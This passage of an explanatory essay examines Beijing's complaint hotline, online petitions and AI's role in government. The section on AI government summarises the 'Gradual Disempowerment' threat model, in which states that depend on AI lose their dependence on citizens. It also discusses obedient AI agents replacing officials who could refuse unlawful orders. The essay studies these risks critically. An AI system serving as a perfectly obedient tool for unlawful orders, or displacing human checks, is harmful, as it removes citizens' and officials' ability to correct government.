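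Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues argue that this system creates some of the time pressure it is supposed to relieve. Once every request has an owner and a deadline, leaders expect faster work. Officials earn points by accepting a request within minutes, so they have to watch their screens constantly. When they solve one person's problem, more residents call. Residents also learn to phrase complaints so that the system treats them as urgent. A caller might benefit from mentioning angry neighbours, like the unemployed man in the county experiment, but if the hotline classes her request as collective, the police will be among those who respond.

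Some demands fit a category but conflict with a policy. Officials call these "unreasonable requests", a label that also covers complaints about cases they consider closed. Examples include challenges to a school admission or to the demolition of an illegal building. Much of the housing that Beijing has demolished in recent years belonged to migrants. Before the reform, a street office could ignore such a call. Now it has to investigate and write a report, although it cannot change the policy. The caller gets more attention, and junior officials take the blame for decisions made above them. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues call this "responsibility without accountability".

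Separate calls about the same problem can sometimes change policy, though. Since 2021 the city has analysed its records to find the most common problems and tackled a group of them each year. The 13 for 2025 included rural water supply and charging points for electric cars. The forum's news centre describes a retired teacher who could not find a nearby nursing home for her 89-year-old mother-in-law. Other people had similar trouble, and the city set up more than 1,000 neighbourhood care stations. But officials in Beijing decide which problems to tackle and how, and callers have no say in the decision.

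### Quick fixes and nervous callers

Li and colleagues warn that officials may look for quick fixes that close a case within seven days without addressing its cause. For example, a drain may block every month because its pipe is too narrow. If a crew clears it within a day each time, the street office ends the year with twelve solved cases and probably twelve satisfied callers. If the office instead spends two months getting another department to replace the pipe, it has one overdue case.

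The city gives officials some reason to replace the pipe. A daily report to its Party committee lists the ten streets and towns with the most requests, and leaders question those that rank high. But an office can also get off the list by discouraging people from calling. An official in one town with about 600 cases a month complained that some residents keep repeating the same demand, and that each repetition counts as a new case.

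Callers may feel pressure too. In Mr Wang's case the lower offices received his surname and phone number. The hotline can withhold a caller's details from the district if she accuses a local official, because officials have retaliated against people who used the older petition system. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues note that local officials can still identify a caller if they want to. The software flags households that complain often, and it can show whether a caller belongs to a "special population", such as people with mental illness. None of these studies measured how often officials pressure callers to say they are satisfied, but some callers will surely hesitate to give a bad rating to an office that has their phone number and that they may need again.

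### Replies for the superior's benefit

Petitions are an older way to complain to the Chinese state. In the district that Hu and colleagues studied, the share made online rose from about a third in 2019 to almost 70% in 2023. Residents can use a website or a "delivery-style" service modeled on food-delivery apps. In the delivery-style service, a resident scans a code to "order" a solution, the petition office passes the order to a department, and the resident rates the result.

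Hu and colleagues sorted the replies to 861 petitions from 2022 to 2024 into three kinds. Any member of the public could rate how officials had handled a case, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What officials did | Share of petitions | Cases with a rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied and solved the problem | 31% | 95 of 269 | 92 |
| Replied and took some action, without necessarily solving it | 38% | 166 of 325 | 62 |
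| Replied only | 31% | 148 of 267 | 31 |

The rated cases averaged about 58, far below Beijing's 97.7%, although the scales, places and kinds of request all differ. Fewer than half of the cases were rated, and solved cases were rated least often, so the average for all the petitions may be higher than 58.

Officials did best with questions about existing rules, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn, and fully dealt with 86% of them. They solved 32% of environmental problems and 10% of transport problems. Yet the district reported "completing" 91% of the environmental cases. A petition official explained that completing a case means telling the petitioner the outcome. In one case, residents asked the government to remove chemical plants that gave off toxic gas and got a reply about a suspended housing project for villagers.

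The full picture is probably worse than the table shows, because officials chose which petitions to publish. Disputes over relocation or unfinished flats hardly ever appeared. Until 2024 the office had to post at least 30% of its petitions online. When this requirement stopped counting in its evaluation, the number of posts dropped sharply.

The researchers also interviewed 28 petition officials and 22 petitioners. Petition office staff cannot order other departments to act, but they face discipline if they take longer than seven days to reply. The content of their replies matters less than meeting the deadline. One receptionist helped settle a dispute over the unpaid wages of more than 130 migrant workers, whose employer agreed to pay within ten days. A worker who wanted his money within five days complained about her attitude, and her superiors made an example of her. She decided that staff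 should be "cold and neutral" with petitioners.

Hu and colleagues contrast this "mechanical responsiveness" with performative governance, a term the political scientist Iza Ding used in a 2020 article. Ding studied environmental officials in a Chinese city who could not stop much of the pollution people complained about, so they tried to impress citizens with a show of concern and effort, which she called a "theatrical deployment of language, symbols, and gestures." Petition officials, by contrast, perform mainly for their superiors, by doing things superiors can count, such as sending replies on time.

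The two ideas overlap wherever superiors count citizens' satisfaction, as they do in Beijing. The difference matters most when a citizen realizes the reply is useless. The officials Ding describes have failed, because she was their audience. An official who only needs to close the file has still succeeded, unless a superior asks the citizen what she thought of the reply. Beijing's call-back is a real improvement because it makes a useless reply risky for the official who sends it.

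### Contractors and language models

The person who answers a hotline call may not work for the government. Sixth Tone's *When China’s Fix-Everything Hotline Breaks Down* describes fieldwork in the call centres of two northern cities between 2015 and 2017. In one city, a telecommunications company had taken over most of the hotline's daily work in 2013. Its contract required it to answer at least 96% of calls, and the staff grew from fewer than 10 to more than 30. Callers could get through more easily, and the company's operators were better at calming them down. But one operator said, "Our role is to take flack on the government's behalf," and operators in both cities saw themselves as a "bridge" to departments they could not command.

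Language models are now taking over some of this work. In April 2025 the hotline in Hangzhou, a large city in eastern China, introduced an assistant built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with human staff as a fallback. It handles questions such as which documents someone needs to exchange a number plate. People's Daily Online reports that the assistant received 62,314 questions in 2025, answered 59,370 and had an accuracy rate of 95.2%. But 59,370 is just over 95.2% of 62,314, so the "accuracy rate" may be only the share of questions that got an answer, right or wrong.

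Beijing uses AI at several stages of a complaint. Its dispatch software already used keywords in 2019. At an event in October 2026, visitors tried an app in which AI collects a request's details and writes the work order, according to the Beijing Forum on Swift Response to Public Complaints (2026). AI also assists operators and checks the quality of their work. China Daily reported, probably in 2024, that the hotline was testing a robot that phones people to ask about response, resolution and satisfaction. Two Renmin University researchers wrote in an opinion article for the state broadcaster CGTN that the city plans an AI agent for the hotline and an "urban sentiment index". They put the average time from call to dispatch at 3.7 minutes.

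Zhang Xiaojin of Tsinghua University told 郑 (2026) that many other cities still do little more than answer calls and pass them on.

These accounts come from officials, state media and academics who work closely with them, and none includes an independent test. Some of the uses are probably helpful. For example, a robot could call everyone back, and people might be franker with it than with the town official who handled their complaint. The risk is greater when software decides what kind of request someone is making. Suppose a mother says that the admission rule at the local school is unfair. If a model classifies this as a question and explains the rule, its answer is correct, but no office receives her complaint, so presumably no office's score suffers.

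The number of requests answered directly rose by 25% in 2025, while the number sent to an office fell by 15%. The fall is partly because the statistics no longer count certain requests about companies as dispatched. The annual report does not include the number of direct answers that came from AI.

### What callers gain, and what they cannot do

Mr Wang did not need to know which office was responsible for the rubbish, and it was gone the next day. An election could not have solved his problem that way. Migrants, foreigners and people whom an official has ignored for years can also call. For ordinary local problems, Beijing's hotline seems to give people much more influence over street-level officials than they had in 2017.

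The researchers writing for CGTN call the system "a powerful accountability framework for officials". That is fair by Bovens's definition, since the street secretary with six interviews had to explain himself to Party superiors who could damage his career. He did not have to answer to callers, who provide the evidence but do not attend the meeting and cannot question him. The city publishes the monthly rankings on internal platforms. Callers also have no say in how the city's leaders weight the scores, as when they counted speed twice as much as satisfaction for pandemic requests.

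In the state newspaper Global Times' *Beijing’s 12345 hotline offers global lessons in people-centered governance* (2026), a visiting Argentine scholar said the hotline was "like a real democracy". People do bring it serious political grievances, including 276,000 requests about demolition and relocation and 264,000 about how villages are run in 2025. But a family that objects to losing its home can only make the street office reply on time, not make whoever ordered the demolition defend it. When callers flooded the hotline in the autumn of 2022 with complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care, the street offices that had to answer them had no power to end a lockdown.

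## Does efficient AI government weaken citizens' power to correct it?

Beijing's hotline still needs workers to take calls, inspect rubbish and phone residents back. A government that used AI for most of its decisions and its dealings with citizens would need far fewer such workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens would lose influence over such a government even if its services improved and elections continued.

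### States that need fewer people

Their argument about states runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army.
2. AI systems could eventually do much of this work and generate much of the tax revenue.
3. Governments will have strong reasons to use them. AI may be cheaper and more consistent than human officials, and a country that refuses it may fall behind its rivals.
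4. A government that needs its citizens less has less to lose by ignoring them.
5. Citizens will therefore lose influence, even if they keep the vote.

Citizens could lose power over a government that relies on AI without anyone plotting it or the AI systems disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". Their more extreme scenarios, in which states abandon human interests and humanity may die out, also depend on what happens to the economy and culture.

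Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their people for things like taxes and military service. They add that this dependence is hard to appreciate because no one has ever seen a state without it. For the same reason, though, nobody knows how much of a government's good behaviour comes from needing its citizens and how much from elections.

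AI could weaken citizens' power in at least seven ways. In the table, "shown" means there is good evidence, "plausible" means there is a sound reason to expect something but little direct evidence, and "conjectural" means mostly a guess about conditions nobody has observed.

| Mechanism | Is it happening? | Would it weaken citizens' power? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer officials can refuse or leak | Plausible | Plausible |
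| Government depends less on citizens' work and taxes | Conjectural | Plausible |
| No application or refusal is left to appeal | Shown for some family benefits | Plausible, but avoidable |
| Designers fix the aims before the public sees results | Shown | Plausible |
| Individual fixes dissolve shared grievances | Plausible | Conjectural |
| Officials lose the ability to take the work back | Plausible | Plausible |
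| Satisfied citizens stop watching | Conjectural | Plausible |

### Officials who can refuse

A tax inspector ordered to audit a minister's opponents can refuse or tell a newspaper. If an unlawful order needs the help of 100 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. If AI does most of the work and only five officials need to know, the chance falls to about 10%. The difference may be smaller in practice because officials influence one another, but a minister planning something unlawful would surely still prefer to involve fewer people.

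Kulveit and colleagues note that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and that those people can stand aside while others overthrow it. Autonomous weapons would reduce that risk for a ruler. Better surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they start, so it would have less reason to fear unrest.

An article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, considers AI agents that could do many of the jobs of American civil servants and might be "perfectly obedient" to the president. At present a president depends on civil servants to carry out his orders. Schneier on Security's *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* points out that sweeping executive orders often have no real effect until someone turns them into practice. (DOGE was the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led.)

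But officials can also obstruct what voters want. If a newly elected government promises to pay a benefit to more people, clerks who dislike the policy can lose files and interpret every doubtful case against the applicant. Voters cannot directly remove those clerks. In that case, more obedient software would strengthen voters' control, through ministers, over decisions, and the *Lawfare* article allows that it might bring benefits for "democratic responsiveness". Such software is most dangerous when the minister is breaking the law.

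Automated systems can also keep better records than human officials do. A minister can give an official an improper order in private and later deny it, whereas a computer system can store every instruction it receives. A court with a right to those records might learn more from them than from a nervous witness. But an official can choose to leak evidence of abuse to the public, while a system's logs stay secret until someone with authority releases them. I think automation would help expose abuses if courts and parliaments can demand the logs, but would otherwise help hide them.

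Some governments have begun to replace staff time with software. Ruehl (2026), in *Ready or Not, AI Government Is Already Here*, reports that the US General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing, plans to automate a million work hours a year after cutting nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. A million hours is a year's work for roughly 500 full-time employees. We don't know how many of those employees would ever have received an improper order that they could refuse.

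### A government that needs fewer taxpayers

Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from ordinary people's work and spending. If it neglected its schools, people would eventually become 10% less productive, and it would lose 8. Good schools cost 5, so even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for them. Now suppose AI companies supply 90 of the 100. Neglecting the schools would then lose the government only 1, so if it cared only about revenue, it would stop paying for them.

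The example leaves out elections, in which parents could vote the government out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the state's dependence on its citizens may matter even more than elections do. Pensioners are a difficult case for this view because politicians in democracies court them for their votes, even though they mostly don't work and are too old for the army. One could reply that workers support pensions because they expect to retire themselves, and that nobody has tried running a democracy in which hardly anyone works. That reply has some force, but votes clearly give people some influence even when the economy doesn't depend on their work.

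The best available comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax participate less in politics, and the government can keep the elite and the army loyal by sharing the money with them. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, goes further. It groups Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty" because the state has no reason to look after them.

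That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent heavily on services and public-sector jobs for citizens. The Gulf states better illustrate a different danger, that a government with its own income can afford to treat citizens well without giving them power, as Abu Dhabi does. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one, so the effect may depend on which institutions a country has when the money arrives.

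If so, *Position* sensibly urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to care about citizens. But the tax would not make governments depend on citizens again, because the money would still come from AI and not from people's work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution might even weaken citizens further. People who live on state payments depend on the state for their income. They would be much better off with the payments than without them, but they would need another way to make sure the payments continued.

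Most governments still rely heavily on taxing their citizens, and an AI-funded state is a long way off, so nobody can test the argument on one yet.

### No refusal letter to appeal

Automatic payment, as with family benefits in Estonia and Austria, can leave people whom the software misses with nothing to appeal against.

Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit. When the agency requires a form, 7,000 apply and it wrongly refuses 500 of them. Of those, 100 appeal and 80 win, so 3,420 people go without the benefit. The agency then switches to automatic payment, and its software misses 500 people, none of whom appeal because they never receive a refusal letter.

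The number of appeals has fallen from 100 to zero, so lawyers and journalists have lost evidence they might have used to find out what was going wrong. But I would still choose the automatic system, because the number of people without the benefit has also fallen, from 3,420 to 500. Paperwork deters people from claiming, and those who struggle with a claim form are likely to struggle with an appeal form too.

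The agency could also write to everyone the software assessed and rejected, giving a reason and a way to object. This would recover most of what the agency lost and make the trade-off much less severe, though it would not reach people missing from its records.

The problem is more serious when the government imposes something unpleasant. If software selects a family for a fraud investigation, the family may never learn why an inspector came to the door, and it could not have opted out by leaving a form blank. Sparing people paperwork does not justify keeping that selection secret.

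### Aims fixed in design

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that a human reviewer at the end of a process can do little about choices made at the beginning. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, uses machine learning to produce risk scores that help screen child welfare cases. Before a screener sees a score, someone has already decided which data to use and what the score should predict.

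Santoro illustrates the danger with an invented city whose software manages traffic, energy, policing and budgets. For a simpler example, suppose a council sets its software to choose the road repairs that help the most drivers per pound. A £10,000 repair in a busy district helps 1,000 drivers a day, or 100 for every £1,000. An £8,000 repair in a quiet district helps 400, or 50 for every £1,000, so the software chooses the busy district. An official checks this calculation and the next hundred and finds them all correct. After five years the quiet district's roads are in very poor condition, although no one decided to neglect them.

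Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for checking a system's results but not the earlier choices about its priorities. He distinguishes administrative errors, such as bad data, from political errors, such as never deciding how to weigh fairness between districts against efficiency. Residents complain to elected politicians only once they can see the damage, and by then the priorities are part of the system.

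A human roads manager might have driven through the quiet, neglected district and bent the rule for it. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues more generally that people who carry out a policy shape and modify it as often as they just execute it. But the same manager could also bend the rule for the street where her brother lives, and her habits might show only in years of repair statistics.

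The argument about records is strongest here. A councillor can read the rule "most drivers helped per pound" and object to it before anyone repairs a road. If the council published the rule, residents might have more influence over it than they had over the manager's habits. That advantage disappears if a supplier keeps the rule secret, and it is smaller for systems that learn from data, whose designers may be unable to state the rule in a sentence. Designers certainly fix many aims early, but whether this leaves citizens worse off depends on what the old system was like and how much of the new one they can see.

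### Individual fixes and shared grievances

Suppose a tax office sends 200 people a month the wrong bill, and half of them complain. If the office takes six months to correct each bill, about 600 complainants are waiting at any time. Some of them will meet, and a journalist writing about the problem can easily find a dozen. If an AI assistant corrects each bill within a day of the complaint, only about three are waiting at any time.

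The people who complain are much better off. The other 100 a month still pay the wrong bill, and there is no longer an angry crowd to make anyone look for the cause. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) draws on the institutional history of imperial China to describe a similar danger. Niu argues that when AI helps run an organisation, the public may become less likely to notice and contest its failures, even if the risk of failure is no lower.

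*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) predicts that citizens of an automated state will retreat into "resignation or fragmented acts of resistance", while officials treat criticism as a threat to their authority. This argument is also conceptual. Nobody seems to have tested whether people organise less when a grievance is corrected quickly, case by case, than when the same grievance is corrected slowly.

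Officials can also use software to find patterns, as Beijing does with its hotline records. The tax office could likewise notice that it corrects 100 bills a month and look for the fault, but it would be doing so by choice. The 600 people waiting for a correction could have embarrassed the office if it had chosen not to look.

### Taking the work back

Sorota's opinion essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how an algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. The official seldom overrides it, partly because the institution discourages her and partly because she "has forgotten how". Kulveit and colleagues describe a related problem in the wider economy. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it, so the skills may begin to disappear before AI can do the work.

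Governments have lost skills before. Another Lawfare article describes AI as a second wave after contracting out. Private firms' employees replaced many public servants in the first wave, and privately developed systems may now replace both groups. A department that has dismissed its staff can't easily leave a supplier whose prices rise or whose system makes mistakes.

Elections can still remove governments, and in one respect AI would make a change of government more effective. A new minister who wants a more generous benefit rule now has to retrain thousands of clerks. With AI, she might change the software in a week, but only if her staff understand it and the contract lets her alter it. Otherwise, the system would keep applying the old rule even after voters had replaced the minister.

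If each new government in Norland, the imaginary democracy, needed another four years to rebuild what its predecessor had automated badly, the delay would raise the share of years under bad government from about 7% to about 14%.

Efficient AI government does not have to weaken citizens' power to correct it. A tax office can keep its auditors and give them better tools. This is closer to the recommendation in Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that AI should empower individuals and spread power out. But spare auditors look like waste in years when nothing goes wrong, so a finance minister will be tempted to dismiss them.

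### Do satisfied citizens stop watching?

People who get their refunds on time may pay less attention to the tax office. In the sanctioning model, that would make voters less likely to detect neglect. Sorota thinks many citizens already leave public decisions to experts, and that AI will make this more convenient.

*Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* gives the idea some indirect support. In three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China, accountability mattered most to the legitimacy of AI decisions when the decisions caused people losses, while effectiveness mattered more when people benefited. This suggests that people may not ask who is accountable until something goes wrong, but it does not show that good results make them less watchful over time.

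People have limited attention, so it may also be reasonable for them to watch a reliable office less. But an office may stay reliable only because people are watching it, in which case watching it less could make it less reliable.

### How people react to AI in government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people feel about handing public tasks to AI. Their study, a working paper from May 2025, covers 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government might work, one about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about bail. For each subject, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions:

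- **Human officials** do most of the work, slowly and with some mistakes.
- **AI with benefits** does the work faster and more cheaply.
- **Dependency** adds that the state has lost so many experts that it can hardly go back.
- **Contestability** adds that people have little real chance to challenge a decision.
- **Assessability** adds that nobody can tell how the AI decides.

Participants then said how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that people like them were losing control. For example, they said whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" made the decisions that affected their lives.

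| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and contestability | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Reading about AI's benefits raised people's trust by half a point but also raised their sense of lost control by 0.36 points. People who read the dependency warning scored 1.29 points higher on loss of control than people who read about human officials, and about 0.9 points higher than people who read only about the benefits. In the three groups that read a warning, between 65.6% and 70.5% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

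Wuttke and colleagues describe a danger they call "failure by success". A government introduces AI for routine work, people like the results, and the government uses more AI. As AI spreads, people learn that officials can't explain its decisions, reverse them or manage without it, and they lose trust in the government as well as in the AI.

The experiment supports only part of this account, because it didn't follow anyone over time. The warnings were also strong. In the tax version of the dependency warning, the authority has dismissed many of its auditors, the AI has made systematic errors in self-employed people's returns, and no one left has the expertise to find the cause. Participants were reacting to a failure that had already happened, so their preference for less AI is not surprising.

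The gain in trust is also hard to interpret. The human office was slow and the AI office was fast, so we can't tell whether people trusted the AI or just liked the speed. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". A sixth version with a fast human office would have helped separate the two explanations. The AI itself more likely explains the rise in perceived loss of control, because it is hard to see why a faster refund would make anyone feel less in control.

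Most importantly, the study measured perceived control. Reading a paragraph about the British government did not change participants' actual power over it. People may feel in control of a government that ignores them, or feel powerless just before they help to vote one out.

Other experiments suggest that people want a human to answer for what AI does. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked 978 people in China to imagine that software had calculated their welfare payment. The researchers varied who had to answer for mistakes and who supervised. Participants' trust was about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale when the officials who operated the system had to answer for mistakes than when its developers did. Participants also preferred supervision by citizens to that by political leaders or experts, by less than 0.2 points.

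These effects are small, perhaps because nothing went wrong in the scenario. The distrust of experts may also be partly specific to China, since experts there often have ties to the government. But people who cannot vote their leaders out still rated oversight by citizens highest.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust or support for a policy. Their existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted their answers better. The study suggested that more human involvement and a way to appeal might improve those views. But a government could offer both without giving anyone much chance of changing a decision, so a rise in public confidence would not prove that citizens had more power.

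Wuttke and colleagues expect people to object once they understand what their government has delegated, while Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will be able to do much about it. Both could be right, depending on when people object. If two-thirds of voters want less AI while the tax office still has its auditors, a party can win an election by promising to keep them. If voters reach that view ten years after the auditors have left, the party can promise to bring auditors back, but it will have to find and train new ones first.

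## Can AI give citizens more power over government?

Supporters of AI say it could help governments listen to far more people and help people challenge what governments do, for example by drafting their appeals. A government that hears people better may still ignore them, but a well-drafted appeal can sometimes force an office to change a decision even if nobody there wants to listen.

### Sorting 100,000 responses

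The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors usually read a sample, list the common themes, and then read everything and record which themes each response contains. A government team called the Incubator for AI built a tool, Consult, to do most of this work. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the process:

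1. Software goes through all the available responses to a question and proposes a list of themes.
2. The officials responsible for the policy add, edit or remove themes.
3. A language model matches each response to themes on the approved list.
4. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials read the original responses.

The first live test of Consult used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) compared the themes the software found in responses with those expert reviewers found. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when Consult misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in a response and Consult finds only A and B, the response scores 0.8. The team later tested Consult on a review of the water industry and on Pathways to Work, a plan to change health and disability benefits.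 *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports the scores for the water review.

| Consultation | Consult compared with a reviewer | Two reviewers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Pathways to Work | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The design of the test could by itself explain why Consult seems to agree with people more than people agree with each other. Reviewers of the Pathways to Work responses saw the themes Consult had chosen and then decided whether to edit them. Suppose two reviewers each leave 80% of Consult's choices unchanged, and decide independently which ones to edit. They will both leave the same choice unchanged only 64% of the time, so each will match Consult more often than they match each other. A fairer test would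 have people choose themes before seeing Consult's.

Consult also had trouble with points that were not on its list. In the Scottish test, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, compared with 47 times for Consult. In the main Pathways to Work test, reviewers judged that the list didn't cover 4.5% of the answers (about 3,200). The team found no sign that Consult did worse with disabled people's answers.

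Both evaluations emphasise that Consult puts the common themes in nearly the right order. That order matters less in a consultation than it would in an opinion poll, because people choose whether to respond, so a count of their views is a poor guide to what the public thinks. A consultation is more useful for finding an argument that officials had missed, which may appear in only one response.

### A manifesto that anyone can edit

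When Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, he put his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers suggest changes to one another's code, and invited the public to edit it. He came fifth. He then founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house of parliament in 2025.

A voter can now propose a change by talking to a chatbot, which drafts and files an amendment (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *Rewiring Democracy Now*). Anno decides whether to accept it. Before the party introduced the chatbot, one user suggested public funding for a vaccine that pregnant women can take against RSV, a respiratory virus. The proposal was in Anno's manifesto a day later. Japan has since adopted the policy, though nothing suggests that the user's proposal was the reason.

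The chatbot made it much easier to suggest a change, but each suggestion became much less likely to succeed. According to *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025), a set of informal notes, Anno's team adopted 85 of the 104 proposals for the 2024 manifesto, or 82%. Schneier and Sanders report that the party accepted 348 of about 9,700 suggestions for a later manifesto, or under 4%. About 98% of those suggestions came through the chatbot, and the party accepted 190 of them, a success rate of about 2%. The rate was roughly 80% for the couple of hundred suggestions made without it. People who didn't use the chatbot may have had more developed ideas, and some accepted changes were only technical.

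By the lower-house election of February 2026, Team Mirai's software had collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions. The party won 11 seats. Its rivals had promised to cut the sales tax, but Team Mirai wanted to keep the tax and help families in other ways. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, argues that the chatbot helped the party find voters the other parties had neglected. But Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026) says the party "maintained" its position after considering the feedback, so it may have reached the same view without a chatbot.

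Wichers also found that the chatbot's published code contained a list of blocked terms, which limited what the chatbot would say on some issues. She still considers Team Mirai's approach democratic, because the party has to decide what to do with people's suggestions and voters can punish it for deciding badly.

Voters can punish Team Mirai, but it does not run the country. In *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested* (2026), Anno told Jiji Press that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had little incentive to make concessions because of its large majority.

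### Discussion among millions

The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants AI to help people discuss policy as well as comment on it. She starts from the familiar trade-off that serious discussion is possible among a few dozen people but not among a few million. France tried to involve millions in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests. Its Great National Debate included about 10,000 town-hall meetings, 21 assemblies of randomly chosen citizens and 1.9 million online contributions. Wichers notes that the assemblies came closer to real discussion, while the website mostly gathered opinions.

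In *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, Landemore answers her title question with "a qualified yes". She considers one design in which a huge number of people would deliberate together online, and another in which many small groups of randomly selected citizens would take turns, so that over time a large part of the population could serve. AI could translate, help moderate the discussions and combine what different groups had said. She told Democracy Technologies that she was most excited about a global citizens' assembly connected to the wider public.

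In the best-known experiment, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,700 people. It used participants' opinions on subjects such as immigration to draft a statement for the group to criticise. Participants preferred its statements to ones written by humans, and their views moved closer together. This is good evidence that a model can find wording many people accept, but weaker evidence that it can support mass deliberation, because participants responded to the machine's drafts more than to one another. They also did not choose the questions, and Wichers objects that the designers treated agreement as success.

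Weinberg (2026) thinks AI could support good discussion among tens of thousands of people, but warns that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern it. If 50,000 citizens agreed on a housing policy, a parliament would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

### When officials have nothing to gain

In *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, the political scientist Daniel Berliner doubts that better listening would change much. He accepts that politicians sometimes misunderstand what people want, but argues that hearing from more citizens will not make politicians responsive if they have no incentive to be. Consulting people may even make an unresponsive government look more legitimate.

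The sanctioning model supports his argument. A confidential summary of what voters want does not make voters more likely to detect and punish neglect, but a published one might, because journalists and opponents could compare it with what officials did.

In Pathways to Work, for example, the government did not ask the public about its most disputed proposal, to make it harder to qualify for the main disability benefit. Ministers dropped it in July 2025, when so many of their own MPs opposed it that they risked losing the vote. Consult could have sorted every response perfectly without affecting the outcome.

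Beth Simone Noveck, who was New Jersey's first chief AI strategist, puts more weight on information. In West and Noveck's *How technology can help save democracy* (2026), she says institutions rarely consult the public because they cannot process the replies. She mentions the 22 million comments the US Federal Communications Commission received on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that most of the comments were fake, and software could have helped detect them. But the commissioners repealed the net neutrality rules in 2017 by a vote on party lines, so the software probably would not have changed any commissioner's vote.

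Noveck's example from Brazil is stronger. Anyone can suggest questions for hearings in the Brazilian Senate, and a small staff uses AI to group them and match them to the right hearing. She says most of the questions senators now ask come from the public. The senators were apparently willing to ask these questions but had too few staff to sort them, so ignorance was the obstacle. Asking a citizen's question also requires very little of a senator. Noveck does not say whether any bill changed as a result.

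One way to tell whether officials are ignorant or indifferent is to look at what they did when they already knew about a problem. A council that promptly repairs reported potholes would probably benefit from software that finds more. But if its own survey showed two years ago that residents wanted a late bus and there still isn't one, another summary of their views is unlikely to help. Berliner does think governments can learn about new problems and ideas from the public, but he says some of this learning needs human attention and local knowledge.

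*The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) partly answers Berliner. It accepts that experiments in deliberation have rarely led institutions to respond, and proposes connecting deliberation to collective action. If the same software that helped people agree on a demand also helped them organise behind it, officials would risk more by ignoring them.

### Help with appeals and requests

Someone who appeals against a decision depends less on officials' goodwill, because the law usually obliges somebody to answer. Paperwork is often the obstacle. In the United States, parents of a disabled child may receive a 100-page plan for the help their school district must provide. Noveck's students worked with parents, none of whom spoke English as a first language, to build a free tool that summarises and translates these plans. Slaughter and May's *AI-generated DSARs* also suggests that AI may benefit people who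 used to struggle with formal correspondence.

The best recent figures are for freedom of information (FOI) requests, which oblige public bodies to release documents unless an exemption applies. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that British government departments and agencies received a record 94,526 requests in 2025, up 14% in a year. MFMac's *FOI and AI* (2026) reports that appeals to Scotland's information commissioner rose by 83% over a year.

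It is not clear how much of this growth is due to AI. *New ICO guidance* (2026), by mySociety, a charity that runs a website for making requests, says "the jury is still out". None of the totals separates requests written with AI from the rest or includes success rates for each group, so they cannot show that people who use AI obtain more documents.

People who use AI to write freedom of information requests might even obtain fewer records. ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), from the British information regulator, says that some misquote the law. A long request full of invented legal points may force an office to ask what the person wants, and mySociety notes that this restarts the 20 working days the office has to reply. Someone who wants one inspection report would do better to ask for it in a single sentence.

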